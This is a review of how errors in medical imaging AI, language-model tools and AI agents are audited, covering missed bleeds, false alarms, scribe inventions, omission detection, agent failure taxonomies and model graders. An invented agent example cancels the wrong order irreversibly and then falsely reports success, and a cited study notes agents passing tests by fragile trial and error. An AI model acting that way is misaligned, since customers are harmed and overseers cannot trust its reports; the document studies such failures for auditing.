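On average, the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but it agreed with one person on 91.5% of the labels and with the other on 84.5%. The kappa between the two people was also modest, so matching it is not a demanding standard. Because the model had a ready-made list of categories, the result supports using a language model to apply an error taxonomy that people have written, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have found the categories itself.

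Some researchers still prefer to do all the sorting by hand. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classifies 705 problems that users reported when running open-source language models, mostly technical faults rather than wrong answers. Two people labelled each report. The researchers chose not to use a language model for this, partly because new kinds of failure are often missing from its training data.

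## Audits of imaging systems in clinical use

Auditors of commercial imaging software seldom have access to its internal features, and often not even to its scores. They get a yes or no for each scan and a mark on the suspicious area, and a radiologist writes down a likely cause for each error. Three teams have recently audited software that flags bleeding inside the skull on CT scans in this way, so audits of the same task can be compared.

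*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) checked a product called qER at Medica, a company whose radiologists read scans remotely for British hospitals. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) tested qER on patients with head injuries in Poitiers, France. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared a rival product from Aidoc with trainee radiologists in an emergency department in Geneva.

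| | UK | Poitiers | Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,315 | 682 | 2,153 |
| Scans with bleeding | 112 | 98 | 331 |
| Reference standard | One of 30 radiologists per scan, who also saw the software's output | Two radiologists, who did not see it | The hospital's final report, written without it |
| Who reviewed the errors | The same radiologist | A neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon (missed bleeds) | One senior radiologist (flagged scans) |
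| False negatives | 16 (14%) | 11 (11%) | 53 (16%) |
| False positives | 69 (5.7%) | 46 (7.9%) | 101 (5.5%) |

The Poitiers study had the best reference standard, because two radiologists re-read every scan. They found three mistakes in the hospital's final reports, and the software was right on all three scans. If they had trusted the reports, as the Geneva team did, they would have counted 13 false negatives and 47 false positives.

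The UK auditors looked at each scan first, but gave their verdict only after seeing the original report and the software's output. Only one radiologist judged each scan, so the audit does not show how often two would have agreed. But the audit used a random sample of all scans, so the auditors also re-read cases that the software and the original radiologist had both called normal.

### Which bleeds the software missed

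Most of the missed bleeds were small. In the UK audit, nine of the 16 were subarachnoid (in the fluid-filled space around the brain), and the auditors called eight of those nine "small" or "tiny". They considered none of the 16 significant. The Poitiers reviewers graded the 11 misses they reviewed on NIRIS, a scale of severity and likely consequences for head injuries. Ten were grade 1. The other was grade 2, in an 83-year-old who went home after four days without intervention.

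These outcomes are only partly reassuring. Radiologists found the bleeds that the software missed, so doctors could monitor those patients. Their recovery is weak evidence of what would have happened if everyone had relied on the software.

Pettet and colleagues conclude that qER tends to miss small subarachnoid bleeds. That may be true, but they give the types of bleeding only for the misses, so readers cannot work out the miss rate for each type. The Geneva study also gives the total number of bleeds of each type.

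| Type of bleeding (Geneva) | Scans | Missed | Miss rate | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdural (under the brain's outer lining), fresh | 53 | 19 | 36% | 36% |
| Subdural, older | 12 | 8 | 67% | 15% |
| Subarachnoid | 70 | 15 | 21% | 28% |
| Within the brain tissue | 58 | 7 | 12% | 13% |
| Epidural (outside the lining) | 8 | 1 | 13% | 2% |
| Several types at once | 130 | 3 | 2% | 6% |

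The software missed eight of the 12 older subdural bleeds (67%, exact 95% interval 35% to 90%), although this type of bleed would rank well down a list ordered only by number of misses. Pedrini and colleagues suggest a plausible cause, that older blood is less dense than fresh blood on CT.

The software also missed 31% of cases with bleeding at a single site but only 5% of those with several sites. The researchers suggest that this is because a scan counts as positive if the software marks even one site. The figures are consistent with that explanation. If the software missed each site independently 31% of the time, it would miss both of two sites about 9% of the time and all of three about 3%. However, patients who bleed in several places may also have larger bleeds, which would also lower the miss rate.

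The 19 fresh subdural bleeds that the software missed were 2 to 5 mm thick, but the paper does not give the thickness of those the software found, so the effect of size is harder to judge.

### What set off the false alarms

All three teams sorted their false positives by apparent cause. The table below puts their categories side by side as closely as they allow.

| Apparent cause | UK | Poitiers | Geneva |
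|---|---|---|---|
| Movement and other artefacts | 21 (30%) | 9 (20%) | 16 (16%) |
| Calcification | 14 (20%) | 16 (35%) | 10 (10%) |
| Tumours and other dense masses | 15 (22%) | 7 (15%) | 16 (16%) |
| Blood vessels (in Poitiers, all normal findings) | 12 (17%) | 6 (13%) | 10 (10%) |
| Folds of the brain's outer lining | 1 (1%) | none listed | 35 (35%) |
| Other or unknown | 6 (9%) | 8 (17%) | 14 (14%) |

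Calcium, some tumours, some veins and thickened lining look bright on CT, just as fresh blood does. These structures account for most of the false alarms in each study. Pedrini and colleagues note that radiologists easily recognise them, so this is an unusually clear case of software and people making different mistakes.

The leading cause of false alarms differs from audit to audit. The brain's lining set off a third of Aidoc's false alarms and almost none of qER's. Aidoc's software may well have a special problem with the lining, but the difference could also come from how the audits were done. Each team made up its own categories, so one radiologist might label a bright fold of lining "thickening", another "calcification" and a third a normal finding. The teams also studied different patients. Even the two audits of qER found different main causes, perhaps because one covered all urgent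 head scans and the other only injuries, or because the software versions were different.

None of the three studies reports how common calcification was among all the scans without bleeding. In Poitiers, calcification caused 16 false alarms among 584 such scans. If 20% of the 584 showed calcification, about one calcified scan in seven produced a false alarm, but if 60% did, fewer than one in 20 did so. Tumours caused fewer false alarms than calcification, but they are presumably much rarer, so a scan with a tumour could easily be more likely to produce a false alarm than one with calcification.

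The software's marks on the images give limited evidence of what caused a false alarm. When a mark sits on a calcified spot, the calcification is probably the cause. Movement blurs the whole scan, so a mark's position cannot show that movement caused the false alarm. If 30% of all the UK scans had some movement, finding it in 30% of the false alarms would not suggest that movement causes them.

A group's share of the false alarms can be misleading unless it is compared with the group's share of the scans. In the Geneva data, about half the false alarms (52 of 101) came from scans that doctors had ordered because they suspected bleeding, but 54% of all the scans without bleeding were ordered for the same reason. The false-positive rate was 5.3% both on those scans and on scans for a suspected stroke caused by a blocked vessel.

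In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labelled every mark the software made as right or wrong. Of its 420 marks, 304 were false. Tiny calcium specks accounted for 105 of these and dense areas for 99.

The radiologists also labelled the correct marks, so the study shows how reliable each kind of mark is. Of the marks on masses, 24% were false, compared with 87% of those on calcium specks and 97% of those on dense areas. These percentages would be higher in ordinary screening, since 85 of the 220 women in the study had cancer. They also don't show what share of dense areas the system marks.

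### Lung cancers in plain view

In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) ran Samsung's lung nodule software on 5,722 chest X-rays that family doctors in Sheffield had requested. They then checked which patients received a cancer diagnosis, and a chest radiologist re-examined all the films of the 92 who did.

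The researchers list 34 cancers that the software missed, and the radiologist could see 22 of them on the X-rays. About 14 of the 22 were masses, which are more than 30 mm across. Others had caused a lung to collapse or fluid to collect around it.

The software probably missed large masses because its developers had trained it on nodules, which are by definition smaller than 30 mm. A doctor would expect any tool that can find a 10 mm nodule to find a 40 mm mass, so this failure is dangerous in a way that a missed faint shadow is not. An auditor should also record the size of each missed finding, because someone who wrote only "obvious cancer, no reason for the miss" 14 times could not identify this pattern from the notes.

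The radiologist knew which patients had cancer, which makes a tumour easier to see, as the mammogram studies in an earlier section showed. Even so, the paper's percentages imply that the software correctly marked five cancers that the radiologist could not see on the X-rays, though some of those marks may have been correct by chance.

The software also flagged films from 943 patients who did not have cancer. In 70% of these it had marked normal anatomy, such as the end of the first rib or the shadow of a nipple. Base rates are less of a concern here, because nearly every film shows the first ribs. If every flagged patient had been given a CT scan, the hospital would have done 999 scans and found 61% of the cancers. Acting on the radiologists' reports would have led to 171 scans and found 66% of the cancers.

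Maiter and colleagues suspect the training data, which came from a single South Korean centre and showed cancer in one film in five, but they could not test this.

### The panel that reviews DERM's missed cancers

Most imaging audits rely on one or two specialists, but Skin Analytics, which makes the skin cancer system DERM, uses a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert. The panel reviews cancers that a second reader found among patients DERM would have discharged, and lesions that came back after discharge and turned out to be cancer. Thomas and colleagues call this procedure a root cause analysis.

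1. Reviewers read the pathology report for the type and stage of the cancer, and for any sign that the pathologist was unsure.
2. The panel examines the photographs, the dermatoscope images and the rest of the case file.
3. The panel decides what contributed to the miss. Its labels include a lesion that DERM should never have assessed or some other technical factor, an unusual presentation, and a failure of the AI itself.
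4. If the patient was discharged and later returned, the panel also judges whether the cancer was probably there at the first visit or developed afterwards.
5. The case goes into a risk register, where the company looks for common themes. Agreed thresholds trigger a deeper review.

The labels are useful because they suggest different remedies. If staff photographed a lesion that DERM should not assess, better instructions for staff might help, but retraining the model will not. The company's routine checks also found a few images that staff had taken with an unapproved lens, which no change to the model would fix either.

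An early version of DERM classified three rare cancers as benign. One was a lymphoma with visible skin changes. The other two were deposits of melanoma under skin that looked normal, and the panel decided that these lesions had not been suitable for the service. That decision seems fair when judging the software, but as with pneumonia that does not show on a chest film, a hospital counting its missed cancers has to include them.

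"Unusual presentation" is the weakest of the labels because, like "subtle", it is easy to apply in hindsight. Readers can tell from the labels who should act, but not which lesions DERM tends to miss. To show which, the register would need to record features such as colour, size and position for the missed cancers and for a sample of those DERM caught.

### Ranking the risks

To decide which problems to tackle first, Liu and colleagues use failure modes and effects analysis. Before looking at any errors, the team maps the software and the steps of care around it, and lists what could go wrong at each step and what would follow. Each risk then gets a risk priority number, which combines three scores. Engineers usually multiply them:

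risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The hip fracture audit scored severity from 1 (no injury and no need to intervene) to 4 (possible injury or death), and occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). It left out detection because staff could not easily catch most failures, so nearly every risk would have had the same score. In the example below, a detection score of 1 means staff almost always catch the failure in time, and 4 means they almost never do.

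The occurrence scores come from the UK audit of bleed-detection software, but the severity and detection scores are invented. Medica had 27,432 eligible scans over about 126 days, or about 218 a day. At the audit's error rates, the software would miss between two and three bleeds a day and raise three or four false alarms attributed to movement. Both count as "several times a day".

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
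|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleed, when a radiologist reads every scan | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Missed bleed, when nobody reads the scans that the software passes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| False alarm from movement, when a radiologist reads every scan | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The software is the same in the first two rows, but the priority doubles because the hospital has removed a safeguard. The priority therefore depends as much on how the hospital uses the software as on the software itself.

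The priority also depends on who does the scoring. An average hospital among Medica's 44 would send about five scans a day and would have a missed bleed roughly once every 17 days. Its occurrence score might be 2, which would halve the priority, although each patient's risk is the same. It makes sense to compare these numbers between audits within one organisation, but not between a company and a hospital.

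The direction of the detection scale is easy to get wrong. Liu and colleagues write that errors can be tolerable if they score "high for detection", meaning that staff catch them. On that scale, multiplying the scores would push the best-controlled errors to the top of the list.

A more basic flaw of multiplying ranks is that it can give a deadly failure and a harmless one the same score. With severity and occurrence alone, a failure that could kill someone and happens once every six months scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a harmless one that happens several times a day scores 1 × 4 = 4. A careful team would look at everything with a severity of 4 first, whatever the product. Liu and colleagues advise against any cut-off below which a risk counts as acceptable.

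### Choosing what to do

Liu and colleagues separate what a developer can do from what a hospital can do. The table applies their options to the bleeding software.

| Action | Who can take it | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Developer | Add older subdural bleeds to the training scans | Needs more cases, and possibly a new regulatory review |
| Move the threshold | Developer, or a hospital if the product allows it | Raise it to reduce false alarms | The software misses more bleeds |
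| Exclude a group | Either | Send scans with heavy movement straight to a radiologist | Staff must recognise the group before the software runs |
| Add human checks | Hospital | Have a radiologist read every scan that the software passes | Takes time, and people also make mistakes |
| Withdraw the software | Hospital | Go back to reading scans in the old order | Loses the bleeds that only the software found |

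The pattern of errors can rule some of these out. In Geneva, the fresh subdural bleeds that the software missed lay mainly along the folds of the brain's lining, and thickening of the same folds was the main cause of false alarms. Lowering the threshold would probably find more of the thin bleeds but would also flag more of the thick folds. Retraining on many examples of both is more likely to help, because the model needs to tell the two apart. If more examples aren't available, Liu and colleagues suggest giving the existing ones more weight or simulating new ones.

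Pettet and colleagues did not have the model's scores, so they could not predict what a new threshold would do.

Exclusion works best when somebody can spot the problem early, as when a technician sees that a patient is moving. Brain calcification can only be found with a scan, so patients who have it can't be excluded in advance. Liu and colleagues also worry that exclusion could create a two-tier service in which some groups receive worse care.

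How much a human check helps varies a lot. With DERM's earlier version, second readers overruled 583 of 1,561 planned discharges, and 12 of those 583 patients had cancer. That is about 49 extra referrals for each cancer found, which many patients would think worthwhile.

In the breast study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers could see the first reader's marks, which came from either the software or a radiologist. They caught the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, and dismissed it in 13 of the 316 readings where the first reader had found it. They corrected 63% of the software's false marks on large calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. A team that gives a failure a low detection score because it expects radiologists to catch it ought to measure whether they do.

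Withdrawing the software also has a downside. The Geneva residents did better overall, finding 96% of bleeds while the software found 84%, but the software flagged six of the 12 bleeds that the residents missed.

A hospital can make the decision easier by agreeing in advance on a hard stop, a minimum level of performance below which it switches the software off. The rule has to specify how much evidence is enough. For example, if the minimum sensitivity is 80%, the UK audit is inconclusive. In its sample of 112 bleeds, the software's sensitivity was 86%, with a 95% interval of 78% to 92%, so the software would pass if the rule used the estimate but fail if it used the lower limit.

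Liu and colleagues recommend reporting errors even when a safeguard prevented any harm, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard.

### Who should do the audit

Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audits. An audit takes clinical knowledge, statistics and some understanding of machine learning, and medical schools do not teach the three together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its algorithms regularly, but few people have the right training.

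Developers have the scores and the training data. They also see errors from many hospitals, which helps them study rare failures. A hospital that finds one missed bleed every 17 days would need well over a year to collect 30. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, had results from eleven British skin cancer services by 2023. But developers also have an interest in a good result. Four of the UK bleeding audit's seven authors worked for Qure.ai, which makes qER, and Skin Analytics employees helped write the DERM report.

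There is no sign that this distorted the UK error counts. The UK miss rate of 14% is between the rates from Poitiers and Geneva, where the authors list no affiliation with the makers. Judgements are more open to bias than counts are, for example the judgement that none of the missed bleeds was significant, or that a melanoma was not suitable for the service.

Liu and colleagues favour a joint audit by developers, users and the people who run the health service. They also want developers to let hospitals run their own test cases through the software, which doesn't require access to its code. The hospital could reasonably choose the cases and decide the correct answers, while the developer supplies the scores and helps explain the failures. Thomas and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to handle missed cases, and on access to pathology reports, before the software goes into use.

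### What the reporting rules require

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out the CONSORT-AI rules for trial reports. Under item 19, researchers should describe the results of any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors. Researchers who did no such analysis can still comply by explaining why.

Estimates of compliance with item 19 depend heavily on how strictly reviewers read it. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials and found 77% compliance. They counted trials to which the item did not apply as compliant, so the share that reported an error analysis must be lower. They still rank it among the more poorly reported items.

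Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used stricter marking in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. They examined 74 trial reports, nearly all of large language models, and left out any to which an item did not apply. They turned parts of the item into questions, such as how the researchers found errors, what the errors were and how to reduce the risk. A report had to meet all of these parts to comply, and 27 of the 74 (36%) did. The gap between 77% and 36% reflects differences in marking as well as in the trials, so it is not evidence that reporting has got worse.

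Smaller reviews also found error analysis lacking. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* lists it among the three main gaps in both finished trials and published trial plans. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found that only three of 11 studies reported any errors or malfunctions, mostly incidental ones such as poor images and software glitches.

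Ko and colleagues describe two newer guidelines for generative AI. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop or evaluate language models, which should report details of prompts, tuning and updates. MI-CLAIM-GEN is a checklist for research on generative models in medicine. Neither is specific to randomised trials, so CONSORT-AI remains the standard for those trials.

In *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024) set out a plan to count the errors and injuries in randomised trials of medical AI and to describe how researchers analysed them. This would be the most informative review of error audits in trials, but no results appear to have been published by December 2026, although data collection began in April 2024. The plan defines error analysis broadly, as a review of individual errors, a comparison of subgroups or a test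 with deliberately difficult inputs, so a trial that only reported accuracy by age and sex would qualify.

Better trial reports would still cover few imaging products. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts 1,059 radiology devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, of which three had a registered prospective trial. Item 19 did not apply to the three studies of bleeding software because they were not randomised trials.

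The existing documents for cleared devices contain little about errors. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no safety assessment results for 72% of devices, and a mention of algorithmic errors as a possible risk for only 4%. Once the devices were on sale, the FDA received 489 reports of adverse events about just 36 devices. Of the reports, 458 described malfunctions, 30 described injuries and one described a death. *From model failure to system harm* warns that such reports cannot show how often harm occurs. If the software misses a bleed and a radiologist finds it minutes later, the miss is unlikely to be reported.

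## Expert error review of language models and agents

A bleeding detector gives one answer per scan, which is either right or wrong. A language model may write a page that is right in some places, wrong in others and missing something important. There may also be no single right answer, since two good doctors would summarise the same appointment in different words. The auditor therefore has to break the text into statements and check each against the source.

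The invented example below is an AI scribe's note of a telephone consultation. An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the record.

| In the consultation | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cough for two weeks | "Dry cough for two weeks" | Correct |
| No examination | "Chest clear on examination" | Invented statement |
| Takes ramipril 10 mg | "Takes ramipril 5 mg" | Altered fact |
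| Allergic to penicillin | Nothing | Omission |
| Call urgently if you cough up blood | "Call back if cough persists" | Arguable |

The invented examination corresponds to a false positive, and the missing allergy to a false negative. The wrong dose is both, because the note contains a dose that nobody mentioned and lacks the real one. An audit team has to decide beforehand whether to count this as one error or two. It also needs a rule for the last row, which one reviewer might accept as a summary and another call a dangerous omission.

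Nobody can count everything a note correctly leaves out, so specificity has no meaning here. Auditors instead report errors per note or the share of notes with at least one error. If one note in ten has five errors and the rest have none, the average is 0.5 errors per note, but only 10% of notes have an error.

### Medication reviews on NHS records

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested whether OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could find unsafe prescriptions. They gave the model the coded records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, which included diagnoses, prescriptions and test results but no free-text notes. The model had to list the safety issues that needed action and propose what to do.

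The researchers drew 300 patients from a database of 2.1 million adults. One hundred had at least one of ten recognised signs of risky prescribing, and another hundred were similar patients with none. For the last hundred, who also had none, the researchers chose 50 patients the model had flagged and 50 it had not. They excluded 23 patients, mostly because of poor data, which left 277.

The records could not supply the right answers, because doctors changed a patient's medication within three months after 30.8% of the medication reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. A clinician with expertise in medication safety therefore reviewed all 277 patients, using the same records as the model. The clinician marked each issue the model had raised as correct or incorrect, added any it had missed, and judged the proposed action.

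| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the model flag the patients who had an issue? | 206 of 206 (100%) |
| Did it pass the patients who had none? | 59 of 71 (83%) |
| When there was an issue, did it get all the issues right? | 121 of 206 (59%) |
| When it did, was the proposed action fully right? | 71 of 121 (59%) |
| Was the whole output right? | 130 of 277 (47%) |

The model was 96% accurate as a yes/no classifier, but fewer than half of its outputs were fully correct. In 28 patients, every issue it raised was real but it missed others, and yes/no scoring counts those patients as successes.

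Normand and colleagues then sorted the failures by cause. They found 178 in 148 patients.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting despite uncertainty | 51 | Advised withholding methotrexate without asking a specialist, although a serious illness might return |
| Applying a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Advised restarting four kinds of heart drug in a frail 80-year-old who had stopped them nine months earlier |
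| Misunderstanding how British healthcare works | 30 | Treated 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets as a duplicate, although the patient needed both to reach the intended dose |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Described Monomil XL, an angina drug, as containing the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel |
| Choosing an unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 | Advised stopping a contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

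Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. Normand and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is applying medical knowledge in context, so giving a model more reference material would not fix most of the failures.

That conclusion is plausible, but the study's instructions and data may have caused some of the failures. The prompt required specific actions and did not accept a specialist referral alone, and 42 of the 51 failures in the first group involved acting before gathering enough information. The records also had no free-text account of what frail patients wanted from treatment. The ramipril error is harder to explain this way, because the prompt explicitly stated that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose. An auditor of a language model should therefore keep the exact prompt with each case.

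The boundaries between the groups are also uncertain. In 12 of the 23 failures in the last group, the model failed to gather information first, which is also the main fault in the first group. Moving those 12 to the first group would raise its count from 51 to 63 and lower the last group's from 23 to 11. These figures are counts of failures, not error rates.

An experienced clinician judged how much harm each failure would cause if someone followed the model's advice without checking it. About 48% would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could cause severe harm because the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately, without accounting for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart rate.

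The reviewing clinician saw the model's output while judging each patient, which probably made the scores too high. To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. It raised a flag 96% of the time for patients it had originally flagged, but also 37% of the time for patients it had originally passed. If the clinician's answers had not depended on the original output, they should fit the new outputs about equally well. Instead, the researchers calculate that accuracy would drop from 96% to about 88% on the new outputs. They call this gap the minimum effect of seeing the output, but it is a rough estimate, partly because they had chosen 100 of the patients by the model's original answer.

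The perfect sensitivity is especially doubtful. It means the clinician found nothing needing action in any of the 59 patients the model had not flagged, although the model often flagged such patients when run again.

### An audit of three AI scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In 57 consultations, British clinicians spoke to actors playing patients. Another 45 came from a collection of American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product wrote two notes per consultation, and the study had 565 notes in all.

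AI models did most of the reviewing:

1. A language model searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.
2. Two models from different developers compared each of the 5,898 with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if they could defend doing so.
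3. If the two disagreed, a third model decided.

This left 618 verified errors. Some were duplicates from different searches, and the researchers estimate that about 265 were distinct. At least one verified error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The share ranged from 21% to 42% across products, but this is not a fair ranking because the products received the consultations in different ways.

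The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One note halved the maximum dose of paracetamol. Another listed an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The second-largest group was invented names and sexes. One scribe named a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultations were remote.

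The scribes had no patient records, which in a real clinic would often supply the name, sex and date. When the researchers stopped counting invented identities and dates as errors, the share of notes with an error fell to 24.8%.

The rate depends even more on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues compared four ways of judging 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes.

| Reviewer | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
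|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject where defensible | 9% | 28% |
| More lenient model, same instruction | 18% | 55% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10% | 28% |
| Stricter model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79% | 97% |

The first and last rows use the same model, notes and transcripts. Changing only the instruction raised the share of notes with an error from about a quarter to nearly all. "One note in three" therefore comes from a strict standard, and a buyer cannot compare it with another audit's figure without knowing that audit's standard. Biro and colleagues (2025), for example, found errors in 31 of 44 draft notes (70%) from two scribes, but they used human reviewers and different consultations.

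Two clinicians separately checked small samples from the audit without knowing which errors the models had upheld. They confirmed 32 of the 33 upheld errors, but they also judged all 13 errors that the models had rejected to be genuine. Their judgement may have been closer to the lenient standard, or they may have tended to accept whatever was flagged. A better test would also flag some statements known to be correct, to see whether the clinicians recognise them as correct.

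### Why omissions are harder to study than false alarms

When a model raises a false alarm, the auditor can read the invented statement, look for its source and often see what the model confused. An omission leaves no text to examine, so the auditor first has to work out what the model should have written.

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five language models computer activity logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. The models had to identify cyberattacks and explain their reasoning. In one set of logs, attackers had moved from one computer to another 19 times. The best model found seven of these moves, and GPT-5 found one.

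The researchers analysed only false alarms, although there were also many misses. They explain that false alarms were more numerous and are a major burden on security teams, and that a missed attack often comes with no output or explanation. A model that classifies everything as harmless may not mention the event it overlooked.

The researchers read the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18, the models' explanations relied heavily on suspicious names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". In 17, they cited the order of events, such as one program starting another. These patterns suggest possible causes of the errors, but the explanations for correct alarms may cite names and sequences just as often. Four of the 19 may not be errors, because they included activity that a security team might want to investigate, such as turning off system integrity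 checks, even though the original dataset labels it as harmless.

The researchers knew when each attack had happened, so an auditor could compare the log entries around missed attacks with those around detected ones to find what the missed attacks had in common, much as a radiologist compares missed and detected fractures. The models gave no explanations for the auditor to examine.

Automated reviewers have even more trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the scribe audit, tested eight ways of having a language model score clinical notes. The notes were in pairs that were identical except for one error introduced into one of them. The models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%.

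Models found more omissions when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, which gave them something definite to check. Wording the request more carefully did not help much. One version of the listing method caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes, while another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

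The scribe audit probably undercounts omissions for similar reasons. Its models upheld 32% of the possible dose errors but only 6% of the possible omissions. Omissions made up 23% of its verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in three earlier human audits. A human reviewer can use the same remedy by listing the important facts from the consultation before reading the note. The list should come from the recording or transcript, because clinicians' notes have errors too. In the companion paper, an AI review of 98 such notes found at least one material discrepancy in each.

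### Building an error taxonomy from agent transcripts

An AI agent works through a task in steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. Its transcript may be thousands of lines long, and an early mistake can cause all the later ones. In this invented example, a customer asks an agent to cancel their latest order.

| Step | What happened | Auditor's description |
|---|---|---|
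| 1 | The agent found two orders | No failure |
| 2 | It selected the older order | Did not compare the dates |
| 3 | It cancelled that order, which could not be restored | Cancelled the wrong order |
| 4 | A second agent confirmed the cancellation | Did not check which order the customer meant |
| 5 | The first agent reported success | False report |

An auditor who read only the last message would call this a false report. The agent could still have corrected its choice after step 2, so the first unrecoverable failure is step 3. But the cause was in step 2, and a developer would want to know about both.

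*AgentRx* (2026) describes how to turn such descriptions into a taxonomy. Three annotators read transcripts one step at a time. For every failure, they recorded the step, a short description and a reason, without ready-made categories. They then identified the critical failure in each transcript. They kept going until new transcripts revealed no new kinds of failure, a point that social scientists call saturation. They then fixed the definitions and used them to label the remaining transcripts and relabel the earlier ones.

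The best-known taxonomy of this kind is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed for systems in which several agents work together. They studied about 150 transcripts and identified 14 failure modes in three groups:

- **System design.** For example, an agent repeats steps that it has already finished.
- **Misalignment between agents.** For example, one agent ignores information from another.
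- **Task verification.** For example, the agents stop without properly checking the result.

Three annotators independently labelled 15 of the transcripts and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88), but 15 transcripts are too few to show much about the rarer of the 14 modes.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to newer agents that can consult a stronger model, and found that verification failures were still common on software tasks. It also warns that some MAST failures are possible only when agents communicate. For example, an agent working alone cannot ignore another agent's message, and a system with more messages has more chances to fail this way. A fair comparison would divide the number of ignored messages by the number sent.

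*Ask Your Advisor* labelled only failed runs, as most taxonomies do at first, but successful runs can also contain serious mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites research showing that many coding agents pass their tests through fragile trial and error. It also describes a study of 9,374 transcripts in which failed runs seemed longer than successful ones, but were shorter once the researchers controlled for task difficulty. An auditor who had read only the failed transcripts might well have wrongly attributed the failures to their length.

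The final answer can also hide a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly produced the right answer while reviewing each other's work, but never stopped and submitted it. A language model that sees only the answer may mark such a run as correct. The study found that most failures in multi-agent systems produced no error message and were noticed only when somebody inspected the output.

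Language models can apply a taxonomy to far more transcripts than people can read. Cemri and colleagues' automated labeller agreed with experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. But *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had much less success when it gave models whole debates between agents and asked them to choose the labels. The models sometimes recognised broad categories but struggled to decide which message had caused a failure and whether a later message had repaired it, which are the questions that matter most to a developer. The system in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) also builds the categories automatically, and links each one to the incidents behind it so that a person can check them.

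### Checking model graders against experts

A model grader is a language model that marks another model's answers using written criteria. It can extend an expert's review to thousands of cases if it marks them roughly as the expert would. Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, measured how closely one grader's marks matched expert marks.

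Four models each received 67 cases of patients with hearing problems. For each case, the models had to interpret the test results, suggest a diagnosis and recommend what to do, which produced 804 answers. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each answer from A to F by comparing it with a reference answer. It also marked critical errors, such as confusing the left and right ears. Pairs of audiologists then graded two samples of the answers without knowing which model had written each one. The kappas below count close grades as partial agreement.

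| Comparison | Answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two audiologists, all three tasks | 50 | 0.85 |
| Grader with the audiologists' agreed grades, all three tasks | 50 | 0.31 |
| Two audiologists, interpreting test results | 80 | 0.78 |
| Grader with audiologists, interpreting test results | 80 | 0.05 |

The audiologists found a critical error in 26 of the 80 sampled answers. The grader flagged 19 of those 26, along with 34 answers that the audiologists considered free of critical errors. An auditor who used the grader to collect errors would therefore read 53 answers, of which 34 (64%) would be false positives.

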